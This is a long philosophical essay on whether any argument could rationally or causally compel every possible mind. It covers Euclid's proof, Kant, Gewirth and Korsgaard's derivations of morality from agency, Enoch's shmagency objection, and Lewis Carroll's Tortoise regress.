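# Whether any argument could compel assent from every possible reflective mind

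## What it would mean for an argument to compel every mind

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason alone could bring every thinker to the same conclusions. Some, in a tradition dating to Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century, hold that sufficiently rational beings must eventually agree, at least about logic and perhaps about morality. Others hold that for any argument, there is a possible mind that rejects it. The dispute is about whether there could be a universally compelling argument, meaning a single argument that every mind in a stated range would accept, or could not reject without breaking a norm of reason. The most relevant minds are reflective ones, which can examine and revise their own beliefs, aims and ways of reasoning.

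Two people can agree on every fact about minds and still disagree about whether any argument could compel every mind, because they mean different things by "compel" or are considering different sets of minds.

### Reasons and mere causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Many things produce belief without offering any support for it. If a flickering pattern on a screen left everyone who watched it certain that 91, which is 7 × 13, is a prime number, the pattern would cause their belief without giving them a reason for it.

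The pattern would be a shared exploit, an input that produces assent or error in many minds because of how they are built and not through reasons. One rough test is to keep the method and change the claim. A pattern that can make people certain that 91 is prime could presumably make them certain that 93 is prime too, whereas a proof that 97 is prime fails when someone substitutes 91 for 97.

Whether an input persuades as an argument or by other means depends on how it produces assent, which wording alone does not settle. Some fallacies look like valid arguments, and a speech with premises, a conclusion and a "therefore" can persuade a whole audience by exploiting a weakness its members share. The same speech may persuade one listener by its evidence and another by its rhythm.

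### Two readings of "compel"

An argument compels a mind in the causal sense if the mind will in fact assent once exposed to it. An argument compels a mind in the rational sense if withholding assent would break a norm that binds the mind, whether or not the mind actually assents.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick joked about the gap between the rational and causal readings of "compel" in 1981, in a passage that Schmidtz (2002) reprints in *Robert Nozick*. Nozick wrote that a strong philosophical argument "forces someone to a belief", but a hearer who can tolerate being called "irrational" goes away happy with his old opinion. Perhaps, he suggested, philosophers need arguments that kill anyone who refuses the conclusion. The original argument makes it irrational for such a hearer to keep his opinion, but it doesn't cause him to change it.

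Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, develops the rational reading. He starts from Peter van Inwagen's claim that philosophy has no arguments that all qualified philosophers find compelling. This suggests defining an argument as "knockdown" if all the experts accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. Ballantyne rejects this definition because experts with a professional bias might all accept an awful argument, and an excellent one might fail to persuade an expert who has made a mistake or has never heard of it.

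Ballantyne settles on a normative definition, on which an argument is knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt having understood it, would be *strongly* irrational not to accept the conclusion on the basis of the premises. The condition about doubt is there because of cases like Claire's. She understands a knockdown argument but has excellent, though mistaken, grounds to think that she has just swallowed peyote, so she doubts her grasp of the argument and withholds assent, which is not irrational. Without the word "strongly", even a feeble argument would count as knockdown, since rejecting one for no reason at all is a little irrational.

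An argument that meets this standard ought to produce agreement, but it may not. Ballantyne remarks that if the audience is biased, the fault is the audience's. The standard also does not guarantee truth. He suggests that before Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, physicists plausibly had knockdown arguments for the luminiferous ether, a nonexistent medium that they believed carried light.

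A valid argument also doesn't require someone who believes its premises to accept its conclusion, since she can give up a premise instead. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pressed this point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out. Suppose someone believes that the bakery opens every Monday and that today is Monday. It follows that the bakery is open, but she is standing in front of it and the lights are off. The sensible course is to give up one of the two beliefs. Hartry Field, another philosopher of logic, allows for this by stating the norm as a requirement not to believe the premises without also believing the conclusion. She can meet it either by dropping a premise or by accepting the conclusion. On the rational reading, then, an argument compels a particular conclusion only if the hearer cannot reasonably give up its premises either.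 That condition may be easy to meet for proofs about numbers, but meeting it is most of the difficulty for arguments about how to live.

### Assent and action

A person can agree with a conclusion without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) observes that a person can judge that an antibiotic will cure an infection and have no motivation to take it, unless she believes that she has the infection and either wants to be rid of it or thinks that she ought to treat it. Mathematical beliefs likewise do not motivate action on their own.

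Moral judgments seem different, since people who come to think an act wrong usually become less inclined to do it. Philosophers have long disputed whether that link is necessary. The usual test case is the amoralist, an apparently rational and strong-willed person who makes moral judgments but is wholly indifferent to them. If amoralists are possible, a moral argument could win every mind's assent without changing how amoralists act.

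J. L. Mackie, a sceptic about objective values, found the opposite of the amoralist in Plato: someone who learns what to do by knowing the Form of the Good, and whose knowledge ensures that he does it despite any contrary inclination. Mackie thought nothing in the world has such a power. According to the encyclopedia, contemporary philosophers, including those who believe in moral facts, uniformly reject the idea that grasping a moral requirement produces a motive strong enough to override all others. Anyone who hopes for an argument that would make all minds behave well therefore has to show both that every mind would assent and that the assent would govern its behaviour.

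### Which minds

"Every mind" needs a range, and the four in common use give very different claims.

The widest reading of "every mind" includes all physically possible minds, meaning any physical system that forms beliefs and makes choices, however unlike a human. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many of them; he credits Aaron Sloman with describing the task of mapping this space in 1984. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, pictures all of humanity as a tiny dot in this space. He points out that even among minds that a trillion bits can specify, a claim of the form "all minds do X" has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. That is a good reason to doubt such a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, since a claim can have infinitely many chances to be false and still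 be true, as with the claim that every whole number above one has a prime divisor.

A narrower range covers all reasoners who meet a stated condition, such as accepting certain rules of inference, or understanding the argument and having no reason to doubt that they understand it. If the condition is "responds properly to good arguments", the claim that a good argument compels them all is trivially true. The claim has content if someone could check whether a reasoner meets the condition without first seeing how the reasoner responds to the argument. Yudkowsky complains about people who protect their generalisations by declaring that anything that reasons otherwise is "by definition" not a mind. The complaint is fair when they declare this after a counterexample has come up.

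The claim could also be limited to typical humans, who share one brain architecture. An argument might then persuade all of them, either by giving reasons they all accept or by exploiting a weakness they all have. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky, 2008) denies that any argument would persuade all physically possible minds, but allows in passing that some sequence of arguments might compel "any neurologically intact human". Yudkowsky regards that as a quite different matter philosophically, though it may be the one that matters to somebody worried about persuasion in practice.

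Last, a claim may cover only the members of one actual population, for example the adults of one country this year. Such a claim can be true by luck, as when the population happens to be ten geometers and the argument is one of Euclid's proofs.

An argument that compels every mind in a range also compels every mind in any part of that range, and a single mind that withholds assent refutes the claim for every range that includes it. But the ranges are not all nested. Many typical humans fail a condition like "can follow a short proof", and some very strange minds would pass it.

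### One argument for all, or an argument for each

Write C(A, m) for "argument A compels mind m". Two claims sound alike and differ enormously:

- ∃A ∀m C(A, m): there is one argument that works on every mind.
- ∀m ∃A C(A, m): for every mind there is some argument that works on it.

Euclid's theorem about prime numbers shows how much the order matters. According to a number theory text from Gordon College, the theorem strictly means that for any number *n*, there is a prime bigger than *n*. Reversing the order gives the claim that there is a prime bigger than every number, which is absurd.

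For an argument to compel every mind, the same argument must work on all of them. This is a stronger requirement than each mind being persuadable by some argument, which could differ from one mind to the next. A canvasser who wins a farmer's vote by talking about grain prices and a nurse's by talking about hospital beds may have no single argument that would have won both.

The denials also differ in strength. "For every argument, some possible mind rejects it" rules out a universally compelling argument, but it still allows that each mind could be persuaded by an argument tailored to it. To rule that out for a range of minds, one must show that at least one mind in the range rejects every argument.

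In a finite population, all the tailored arguments could be combined into one book and read to everybody, but this would persuade everyone only if no chapter undermined another. The chapter on grain prices, for example, might put off the nurse. For a whole species, the book would also take longer than a lifetime to read. Both problems are minor in a population that is small or whose members are nearly identical.

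### Euclid's proof put to four audiences

Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime is one of the best candidates for an argument that every mind would accept. This version puts the proof in Clark University's online text of the *Elements* into modern words. Take any finite list of primes, find the smallest number that all of them divide, and add one. Some prime divides the result (if the result is itself prime, it divides itself). If that prime were on the list, it would divide both the result and the number just below it, so it would also divide their difference, which is one. No prime divides one, so the list is missing a prime. Since this is true of every finite list, there is no largest prime.

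The new number need not be prime. Starting from 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 gives 30,030 + 1 = 30,031. According to a University of Cambridge page, this is 59 × 509, the product of two primes missing from the original list.

| The proof is put to | Causal reading: does it assent? | Rational reading: does withholding assent break a norm? |
|---|---|---|
| A rock | No | No |
| A machine that always answers "no" | No | Not if it merely prints "no"; yes if it understands the proof and still withholds belief |
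| A competent reasoner new to the proof | Almost certainly, once she has read it | Not beforehand; yes once she has understood it |
| A human who cannot follow it | No, or only on trust | No |

A rock has no beliefs, so it is not a mind in the sense used here, and an argument's failure to persuade it does not show that the argument fails to compel every mind. The rock is relevant because Yudkowsky says that removing every starting assumption from a mind, in the hope of finding a perfectly neutral judge, leaves a rock.

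The machine is a harder case. Scholars have attributed to Kant and the logician Gottlob Frege the view that logic stands to thinking as the rules of chess stand to chess. A player may blunder, but someone who never acknowledges the rules is not playing. On this view, a device that prints "no" both when asked whether 7 is prime and when asked whether 7 is not prime is not thinking, and no norm of thought applies to it. Suppose instead that a system that does follow proofs gives the same output. The causal verdict is unchanged, at least if assent means the machine's output, but the rational verdict depends on what happens inside. If the system understands every step and still does not believe the theorem, it is irrational by Ballantyne's standard, but if it believes the theorem and only its printer is at fault, it has broken no norm of belief.

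If this machine counts as a mind and its output counts as its verdict, then it is a mind that rejects every argument. On the causal reading, even arguments tailored to each mind would then fail to persuade every physically possible mind, because none would persuade this one.

The competent reasoner becomes obliged to believe the theorem only when she understands Euclid's proof, and if she is in Claire's position, she isn't obliged even then. A simple principle that she ought to believe whatever her beliefs imply would put the obligation too early. Her beliefs about numbers already implied the theorem the day before she met the proof, and nobody would call her irrational that day. The encyclopedia's entry on logic gives the extreme case of a proposition that follows from the axioms of arithmetic but whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons. If "ought" implies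 "can", no human ought to believe that proposition just because it follows.

The human who cannot follow the proof has the same excuse. He may still accept the theorem because the teacher seems competent. His belief is then true and perhaps sensible, but it is not based on the premises, as Ballantyne's definition requires. A causal reading that counted his assent would credit the proof with an effect of the teacher's manner, which would have persuaded him of a false theorem just as well.

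Euclid's proof does not compel all typical humans on either reading, because some of them cannot follow it. The proof does not bring those people to assent, and they break no norm by withholding it. On the rational reading, it does compel everyone who understands it and has no reason to doubt that they do, provided that none of them could reasonably give up a premise. This claim does not specify how many people are in that group, so it does not predict how many will agree. Neither reading concerns conduct. For example, a person who accepts the theorem will look for large primes only if she wants to find them.

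People care about the rational reading because the authority of logic and morality seems to many of them to depend on it. If a mind could reject every moral argument without making a mistake, morality begins to look like local taste. The causal reading matters for the safety of any society that decides by argument. Such a society needs members whom arguments can persuade, and some writers now fear that a single well-made argument could compel them all to agree.

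## Deriving morality from rational agency, from Kant in 1785 to now

Moral arguments usually need a moral premise, which someone who cares nothing for morality can reject. Kant and his successors looked for a starting point that even this person would have to accept, and settled on the fact that she acts and reasons about how to act. If moral requirements followed from that alone, they would bind anyone able to ask why she should obey them.

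### Hume on reason and ends

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reasoning alone cannot give us goals. On his account, we use reason to discover truths, either by comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, or by working out causes and effects. A desire doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, so it cannot be true or false, and Hume concluded that it cannot conflict with reason either. Reasoning can still change what people want by correcting their beliefs. Someone who wants to eat a mushroom will usually stop wanting to when she learns that it is poisonous, but only because she already wants to stay alive. Hume held that even a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no mistake of reason merely by having that preference.

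Hume still expected people to agree about a good deal of morality, because he thought humans share a capacity for sympathy. On his view, a mind without that capacity could follow every moral argument, get all its facts right and remain unmoved without breaking any norm of reason. Anyone who thinks a moral argument could rationally compel such a mind has to find an end or principle that reasoning itself requires.

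### Kant's argument

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) looks for such a principle in the idea of an unconditional command. Most practical advice is conditional. "If you want to pass the exam, study" does not apply to a student who no longer wants to pass. Kant called such commands hypothetical imperatives. Moral demands don't seem to lapse in the same way, since a debtor still owes the money if he stops caring about honesty. Kant called a command that holds whatever a person wants a categorical imperative, and he asked what such a command could require.

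In Kant's view, the moral law can't require people to pursue wealth or fame, because its authority would then depend on their wanting those things. Once he sets aside every particular end, all that remains is the idea of a law that holds for every rational being, and the demand that people's principles of action conform to it. He called the principle a person acts on her maxim. His formula is that she should act only on a maxim that she could at the same time will to be a universal law.

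Many commentators find a gap in this derivation. An egoist can agree that whatever law binds her binds every rational being, and then propose the law "everyone should do what benefits them most". Her law is universal in form, but Kant's formula also requires that she be able to *will* that everyone act on her maxim, including when they do so at her expense. That requirement doesn't obviously follow from the bare idea of a law that holds for everyone.

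Kant's best-known test case is a man who needs money and knows that he could never repay a loan. Nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay, so he considers promising falsely. His maxim is roughly "when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay, knowing that I won't". He then has to imagine a world in which everyone in need acts on this maxim, as if by a law of nature. Nobody in that world would believe such a promise, so he couldn't get a loan by making one. He therefore cannot consistently will both his plan and a world in which everyone follows it, because the plan relies on other people being more honest than he is. Kant objects to this inconsistency, not to damage to public trust, which a single lie might not cause.

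Kant thought some other maxims could hold universally without contradiction, but that nobody could will that they do. A world in which no one helps anyone is easy to conceive, but each person has purposes for which she may need help, so she cannot will that help never be available. A being that never needed anything from others might consistently will such a world, so even if the argument works for humans, it may not work for every possible mind.

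Having described what a categorical imperative would require if there were one, Kant turned to freedom in the last part of the *Groundwork* to show that one actually binds people. He argued that a will is free if it can act without alien causes determining it, and he counted a person's inclinations among these causes. A will that followed no law would move at random, which is not choosing. A free will must therefore follow a law, and since the law cannot come from outside, the will must give it to itself, which Kant called autonomy. He thought the only law that takes nothing from outside objects or inclinations is the requirement to act on maxims that one could will as universal laws. He concluded that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing.

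Kant argued that nobody can deliberate without assuming that they are free, though he did not claim to prove that they are. A judge who came to believe that a drug had caused her verdict would stop regarding it as her judgment, and a person deciding what to do must likewise regard the decision as her own. Kant held that, for practical purposes, this assumption puts her under the same laws as a proof of her freedom would.

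The egoist can also object that she seems to give herself a law when she resolves always to promote her own interests. Kant would answer that her law takes its content from her inclinations, and so from outside her will. Hume would have asked why a person's own desires should count as outside her. Much of the later debate is about whether anything in the idea of acting commits a person to Kant's view of her desires.

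In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant reversed the order of the argument. He now wrote that people are directly aware that the moral law binds them, and that they learn from this awareness that they are free. He called the awareness a "fact of reason" and held that people cannot derive it from anything more basic. He imagined a ruler who threatens a man with immediate execution unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure what he would do, but he will admit that he could refuse, because he recognises that he ought to.

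Schafer (2019), in *Kant*, treats the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) as the canonical statement of Kant's view. He concludes that Kant did not mean his account to persuade every kind of moral sceptic, though he allows that Kant may have considered a more ambitious aim in the *Groundwork*. On this reading, Kant came to think that the case for morality has to begin with an awareness of being under moral law, which he attributed to everyone who forms maxims, but he had no argument from neutral premises for someone who sincerely reports lacking that awareness.

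### Hegel's charge that the test is empty

G. W. F. Hegel argued in his *Philosophy of Right* (1820) that Kant's test produces no duties on its own. A world without property contains no contradiction, he wrote, and neither does a world without people. Theft contradicts something only if one assumes that property should exist. Likewise, if universal lying put an end to promising, the resulting world without promises would be consistent. Kant seems to get a duty out of his test only by first assuming that the practice is worth keeping.

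The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in 1985 that the contradiction lies between the man's maxim and his own purpose. He intends to get money by making a promise, but if everyone did the same, the promise wouldn't get him the money. Kant therefore doesn't have to assume that promising is valuable, because the test relies only on the borrower's own plan.

Korsgaard's reply works well for promises, but less well for violence, which does not depend on a shared practice. Someone who kills out of hatred wants his enemy dead, and killing achieves that just as well when everybody does it. Korsgaard herself treated such cases as a difficulty. The test also seems to rule out harmless plans. A commuter who leaves home at half past five to avoid the traffic would fail to avoid it if everyone left then. She can pass the test by rewording her maxim as "leave when the roads are quiet",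 since universal adoption would only spread the traffic out. But then the verdict depends on which wording is right, and Kantians need a way to decide this without relying on the verdict they want.

### Gewirth's derivation

Another American philosopher, Alan Gewirth, tried in *Reason and Morality* (1978) to derive moral rights from the bare fact of acting for a purpose. He set out what any agent must accept, from her own point of view, if she is not to contradict herself. In outline:

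1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least to the extent of thinking it worth acting for.
3. I can't act for any purpose at all without freedom, meaning control over my own behaviour, and some basic well-being, such as life and health. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
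6. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right, and I ought to respect theirs.

Gewirth's derivation assumes only that the agent thinks his purpose is worth pursuing, whether or not it really is good. Even a thief thinks this of his theft. If the derivation works, a thief who denies his victims' rights contradicts something he accepts merely by stealing.

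Most critics attack the step from "I must have freedom and well-being" to "I have a right to them". Gewirth defended it by arguing that an agent who denies having the right has to accept that other people may take her freedom and well-being away. He argued that she cannot accept this while also holding that she must have them.

Two castaways have enough water for one, and each needs it to pursue any purpose at all. Each can fight to keep the water and still think that the other does nothing wrong by fighting back. When one of them thinks "I must have it", she means that her own purposes require it. She can also think "he may try to take it" without contradicting herself, because she means that he would break no rule by trying. Alasdair MacIntyre added in *After Virtue* (1981) that rights presuppose socially established rules. He compared claiming a right where there are no such rules to presenting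 a cheque in a society that has no money.

Gewirth can reply that at this stage the "right" is only a demand the agent makes from her own standpoint, which other people don't yet have to accept. That makes the disputed step easier, but it weakens the conclusion. If my right is only a demand I make for the sake of my own purposes, consistency requires me to admit that every other agent has equally good grounds for making the same demand. I can admit this and still have no reason to comply with their demands. Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth at book length in 1991, but most philosophers who have examined the derivation remain unconvinced. The example of the castaways suggests that they are right, since neither castaway has to give up any belief to go on fighting.

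### Korsgaard and the value of humanity

Korsgaard offered her own derivation in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A person who notices a desire can step back and ask whether to act on it. Having the desire doesn't settle that question, so she needs a reason. Korsgaard thinks people find their reasons in what she calls practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as a nurse has a reason to stay with a frightened patient when she would rather go home.

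She could stop thinking of herself as a nurse, and she could give up most of her other identities too. But if she gave up all of them, she would have no reason to do anything. She needs some identity because she is a reflective creature and cannot act without reasons. Korsgaard, following Kant, calls this reflective nature her "humanity". Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats any of their own reasons as genuine must therefore value their own humanity.

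Even if this succeeds, it gives nobody a reason to value anyone else's humanity. A ruthless man can accept that everyone must value their own humanity and still place no value on anyone else's. Korsgaard recognized this problem in her objection to a rival who tried to build morality out of self-interest. If each person's reasons belonged to that person alone, she argued, being consistent "would not force me to take your reasons into account" (quoted in Samuel 2023, *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*).

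Korsgaard argues that reasons, like meanings, are shared by nature. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could understand. On her view, if you call out a stranger's name in the street, you give her a reason to stop, and if she walks on, she is ignoring you, not just hearing a noise.

However, people can share a reason in the sense of understanding it without having to act on it. A burglar can understand exactly why a householder wants to keep her silver without having any reason of his own to leave it there. Korsgaard needs an argument that understanding the householder's reason gives him a reason too, and the comparison with language doesn't clearly provide one.

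Samuel doubts that the derivation would produce the right kind of duty even if it succeeded. If someone promises herself to smile at strangers more often, and one morning passes a stranger without smiling, she breaks her promise but doesn't wrong the stranger. Morality includes duties *owed to* other people, and Samuel suspects that an agent's relation to herself can only produce duties that are *about* them. He prefers the idea, from Hegel and J. G. Fichte, that being an agent already involves standing in relations of mutual recognition with other agents. On this view, a mind that had never recognised another as an agent might not be an agent itself, in which case the norms of agency would not apply to it.

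### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's later work, including *Self-Constitution* (2009), and J. David Velleman's work helped turn this kind of argument into a general programme called constitutivism. Constitutivists hold that norms binding every agent follow from what it is to be an agent, but they disagree about what that is. Korsgaard thinks that to act is to make oneself into a unified person, which requires following Kant's categorical imperative, while Velleman thinks that agents, in acting, aim to make sense to themselves.

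Constitutivists often compare agency with chess. Someone is playing chess only if she is trying to checkmate her opponent, and this aim determines which moves are good. No one needs a further rule to show that chess players should try for checkmate. If action has an aim of this kind, an agent who asks why she should care about it has misunderstood what she is already doing.

The best-known objection comes from Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*. He grants constitutivists their account of agency and that norms follow from it, but argues that the aim of agency gives you reasons only if you have a reason to be an agent. Similarly, the aim of chess gives you a reason to make a move only if you have a reason to play. If you are playing in a building that is about to collapse, advancing your rook may be the correct chess move, but you should leave. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like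 an agent but without the aim that supposedly defines agency. When told that agents must be moral, the shmagent asks why it should be an agent. Constitutivists can't answer by citing the norms of agency, because those norms apply only to agents. If they cite some other reason, they admit that not all reasons come from agency.

Many constitutivists reply that nobody can escape agency. People can stop playing chess, but Korsgaard describes them as "condemned to choice and action", since choosing not to act is itself a choice. Luca Ferrero argues more carefully that every other activity a person might take up falls within agency, and that even asking whether to be an agent exercises it. A shmagent who demanded reasons would therefore already be an agent.

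Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to avoid something doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. He also thought constitutivists were treating the shmagent as an opponent to beat in a debate, when it stands for a gap in their own theory. He compared the shmagent to a philosopher who publishes a paper against writing philosophy papers. She may be a hypocrite, but people who write papers still have to consider whether her argument is right.

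Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, defends constitutivism but gives up the claim that agency is inescapable. People escape it every night by falling asleep. Nobody can deliberately stop being an agent without performing one last action, but Silverstein compares this to leaving his office, which he can do even though he must first do something inside it.

Silverstein's own defence depends on who is asking Enoch's question. Agents can sensibly ask whether to go on being agents. A patient asks this when she chooses between local and general anaesthetic, and so does a soldier who considers throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. But they are asking what they have reason to do, and on the constitutivist view the norm of agency determines the answer. The norm therefore keeps its authority over agents even when following it means that they stop being agents.

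A being that is not an agent cannot act for reasons, so in Silverstein's view it has no reason to do anything, including to become an agent. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for "shmactions" instead. Silverstein replies that he could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions", and that coining the word would not show that rocks have reasons. If being a reason just means being suitably related to the aim of agency, Enoch's demand for a further reason makes no sense.

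This defence assumes that only creatures who can reason their way to an action can have reasons for it, and Enoch at times appears to reject this. The defence also does not settle what the aim of agency is, or whether anything moral follows from that aim.

Hille Paakkunainen argued in 2018 that constitutivists needn't care whether the shmagent's question makes sense. They are trying to explain why certain considerations are reasons, and such an explanation doesn't have to include another reason. A ball is round because of how its particles are arranged, and the particles don't have to be round. In the same way, features of agency could explain why agents have reasons to keep promises even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

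Paakkunainen agrees with Enoch that an aim doesn't generate reasons just because it defines an activity. If someone made up a game of stealing food from children and then found that he couldn't stop playing, the rules would give him no reason to steal. Constitutivists have to explain why agency is different from this game, but she argues that they already had to explain this before Enoch raised his objection, and that he hasn't shown they can't. She seems right that the objection doesn't refute constitutivism, but a sceptic about morality would still want that explanation.

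### Agents too thin or too few

Evan Tiffany defended a version of Enoch's objection in 2012, accusing constitutivists of using "agent" in two senses. When they argue that nobody can escape agency, they mean something minimal, such as the ability to act for reasons, but when they derive morality from agency, they mean something much richer, such as a commitment to the categorical imperative. A shmagent can agree that it is an agent in the minimal sense and still ask why it should be one in the richer sense.

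Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, thinks that Tiffany begs the question against Korsgaard. She holds that anything that acts for reasons is committed to the categorical imperative, so she doesn't believe in a minimal kind of agency alongside the rich kind. Leffler therefore grants her definition and describes beings that don't meet it. His Martians are intelligent and well informed. Their behaviour comes from beliefs and desires, much as Hume thought human behaviour does, and nothing in their psychology involves testing or universalizing maxims. His Saturnians are moved instead by single mental states that both represent the world and motivate behaviour.

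By Korsgaard's definition, neither species acts, so neither has reasons to act. Yet a Martian can weigh the facts for and against a plan and reach a conclusion about what to do. It appears to have reasons, and it can ask whether it should become an agent. A theory that derives reasons from Korsgaard's kind of agency cannot explain the Martian's reasons, and Leffler concludes that the theory is probably wrong about human reasons too.

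That last inference is open to question, because what explains why humans have reasons might not explain why Martians do. Korsgaard herself thinks that other animals act on instincts as humans act on principles. Leffler replies that Martians are not like other animals, since he can stipulate that they are as sophisticated as anyone likes.

Whether or not Leffler is right about humans, the Martians limit what constitutivists can claim about all possible minds. If agency includes a commitment to universal law, the Martians are not agents, and a derivation of morality from agency doesn't bind them. A definition loose enough to count them as agents leaves out the commitment from which Korsgaard derives morality. Samuel reports a near-consensus that nothing substantive follows from a conception of agency minimal enough to be uncontroversial, but he thinks critics have mistaken Korsgaard's purpose.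 In his view, she mainly wanted to explain why moral facts have a grip on agents, not to derive morality from premises that everyone accepts.

Some constitutivists defend weaker claims. James Dreier claims only that agents as such must take the means to their ends, a requirement that an efficient murderer can meet. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, argues that even modest norms of coherence face the same problem. One of his examples is the norm that anyone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, is irrational if she doesn't believe *q*. Constitutivists may say that a being whose thinking did not follow this pattern would not be an agent. Leffler replies that a being could be very like an agent without ever having been one, so the fact that agents cannot give up a norm doesn't explain why it would bind such a being. Lewis Carroll's 1895 puzzle about whether any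 premise can make a reasoner draw a conclusion concerns the same pattern of inference.

### What success would establish

If one of these derivations worked, it would show that moral norms bind every agent, in whatever sense of "agent" the derivation used. An agent who broke a promise without good reason would be making a mistake by standards she couldn't reject while still acting, and Hume would be wrong that a mind can lack moral desires without violating any norm of reason. But the derivation would not show that every agent behaves morally or could be persuaded to.

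Constitutivists have to allow for wrong action. If following the moral law perfectly were part of what it is to act, nobody could act wrongly, because a wrong act wouldn't be an act. Critics call this the problem of bad action. The usual answer is that agents are subject to the norm, or guided by it to some degree, but often fall short of it. By the same reasoning, an agent can fail to accept the norm even when a philosopher explains it to her.

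A successful derivation would also not oblige every agent to believe it. If Gewirth is right, a thief who has never heard of him still violates his victims' rights. But the thief is no more irrational for not accepting the derivation than someone who hasn't read Euclid's proof is for not accepting the theorem. Paakkunainen notes that even a good philosophical theory leaves some well-informed philosophers unconvinced, and she doesn't count this against constitutivism.

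Bernard Williams, Michael Smith and Sharon Street disagree about whether agents who knew all the relevant facts would come to want the same things. A derivation of morality from agency could be sound even if such agents would still want different things. People can contradict themselves for years, so an agent might follow Gewirth's argument to the end, find no fault in it, and go on stealing, even though she would then be contradicting herself.

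## Lewis Carroll's regress of 1895 and the rules no premise can supply

An agent can draw the conclusion of Gewirth's argument and still go on stealing. The English logician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, imagined a reader who accepts every premise of a valid argument but won't even draw the conclusion.

### The Tortoise and Achilles

The journal *Mind* published Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in 1895. The Tortoise takes two premises and a conclusion from the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*. In slightly modernised wording, they are:

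- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Some readers, the Tortoise observes, might accept A and B but not accept that Z must be true if they are. It asks Achilles to treat it as one of these readers and force it, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept the missing link, and the Tortoise agrees as soon as he has written it in his notebook:

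- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, and asks why it must accept Z. Achilles answers that Z must be true if those three are. But that is another conditional claim, which the Tortoise hasn't yet accepted, so Achilles writes it down too:

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

If the Tortoise still refuses, Achilles declares, logic will take it by the throat and force it. The Tortoise asks him to put that in the notebook as well:

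- (E) If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

Some months later Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

The regress never ends because Achilles makes each new premise in the same way. The added premises C, D, E and so on can be relabelled C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. After *n* additions, the next premise is (A ∧ B ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → Z. The Tortoise accepts everything to the left of the arrow and the whole conditional, but to get from these to Z it would have to make the kind of step it has declined to make all along. From D onwards, the added premises are true whatever A, B and Z are, so the Tortoise's refusal doesn't come from a lack of information.

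### Rules and premises

According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody published a response to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though his logical puzzle from the year before had drawn replies at once. Philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic.

The usual lesson is that a rule of inference has a different role from a premise. Modus ponens is the rule that lets a reasoner infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". She follows the rule by inferring Q. If she only adds a statement of the rule to her beliefs, she has one more premise and still has to make the inference. Achilles went wrong when he conceded that the Tortoise had to accept C before it was obliged to accept Z, because A and B supported Z without C.

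The Tortoise is therefore wrong on the rational reading of "compel", because it understands and accepts A and B but withholds assent from what plainly follows. It violates from the start Field's norm against believing the premises without believing the conclusion. Achilles could write that norm in his notebook too, but the Tortoise would agree to it and still withhold assent. On the causal reading, then, no argument he can write down will make the Tortoise accept the conclusion.

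### Quine on truth by convention

In 1936 the American philosopher W. V. Quine used the regress to argue against the view that logical truths are true by convention. Some philosophers held that they are true because people have decided to hold on to them whatever they observe, which would explain why nobody has to check them by experiment. This would also make logic something like the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

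There are infinitely many logical truths, so nobody could decide on them one at a time, and the conventions have to be general, for example "every sentence of the form 'if P, then P' is true". Applying this convention to a particular sentence, such as "if it is raining, then it is raining", requires an inference. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) quote Quine's summary of the difficulty: "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

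Quine considered whether people could avoid the regress by first behaving in accordance with the conventions and only later putting them into words. He thought this was possible, but that calling such behaviour a convention would explain nothing, since it would look just like the behaviour of people who firmly believed in logic. If he was right, people can't have made logic by agreeing to it, because they needed logic to apply anything they agreed to.

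### Using a rule one cannot justify independently

Suppose someone asks for a justification of modus ponens. A natural answer is that if "P" and "if P, then Q" are both true, then Q is true; here both are true; so Q is true. But that answer uses modus ponens. This circularity is a problem because very bad rules can support themselves too. Arthur Prior invented one in 1960 with the word "tonk". From any sentence P, a tonk-user may infer "P tonk Q", and from "P tonk Q" she may infer Q. She can therefore start from "snow is white", infer "snow is white tonk tonk is reliable", and conclude that tonk is reliable, but she could prove that snow is green in the same way.

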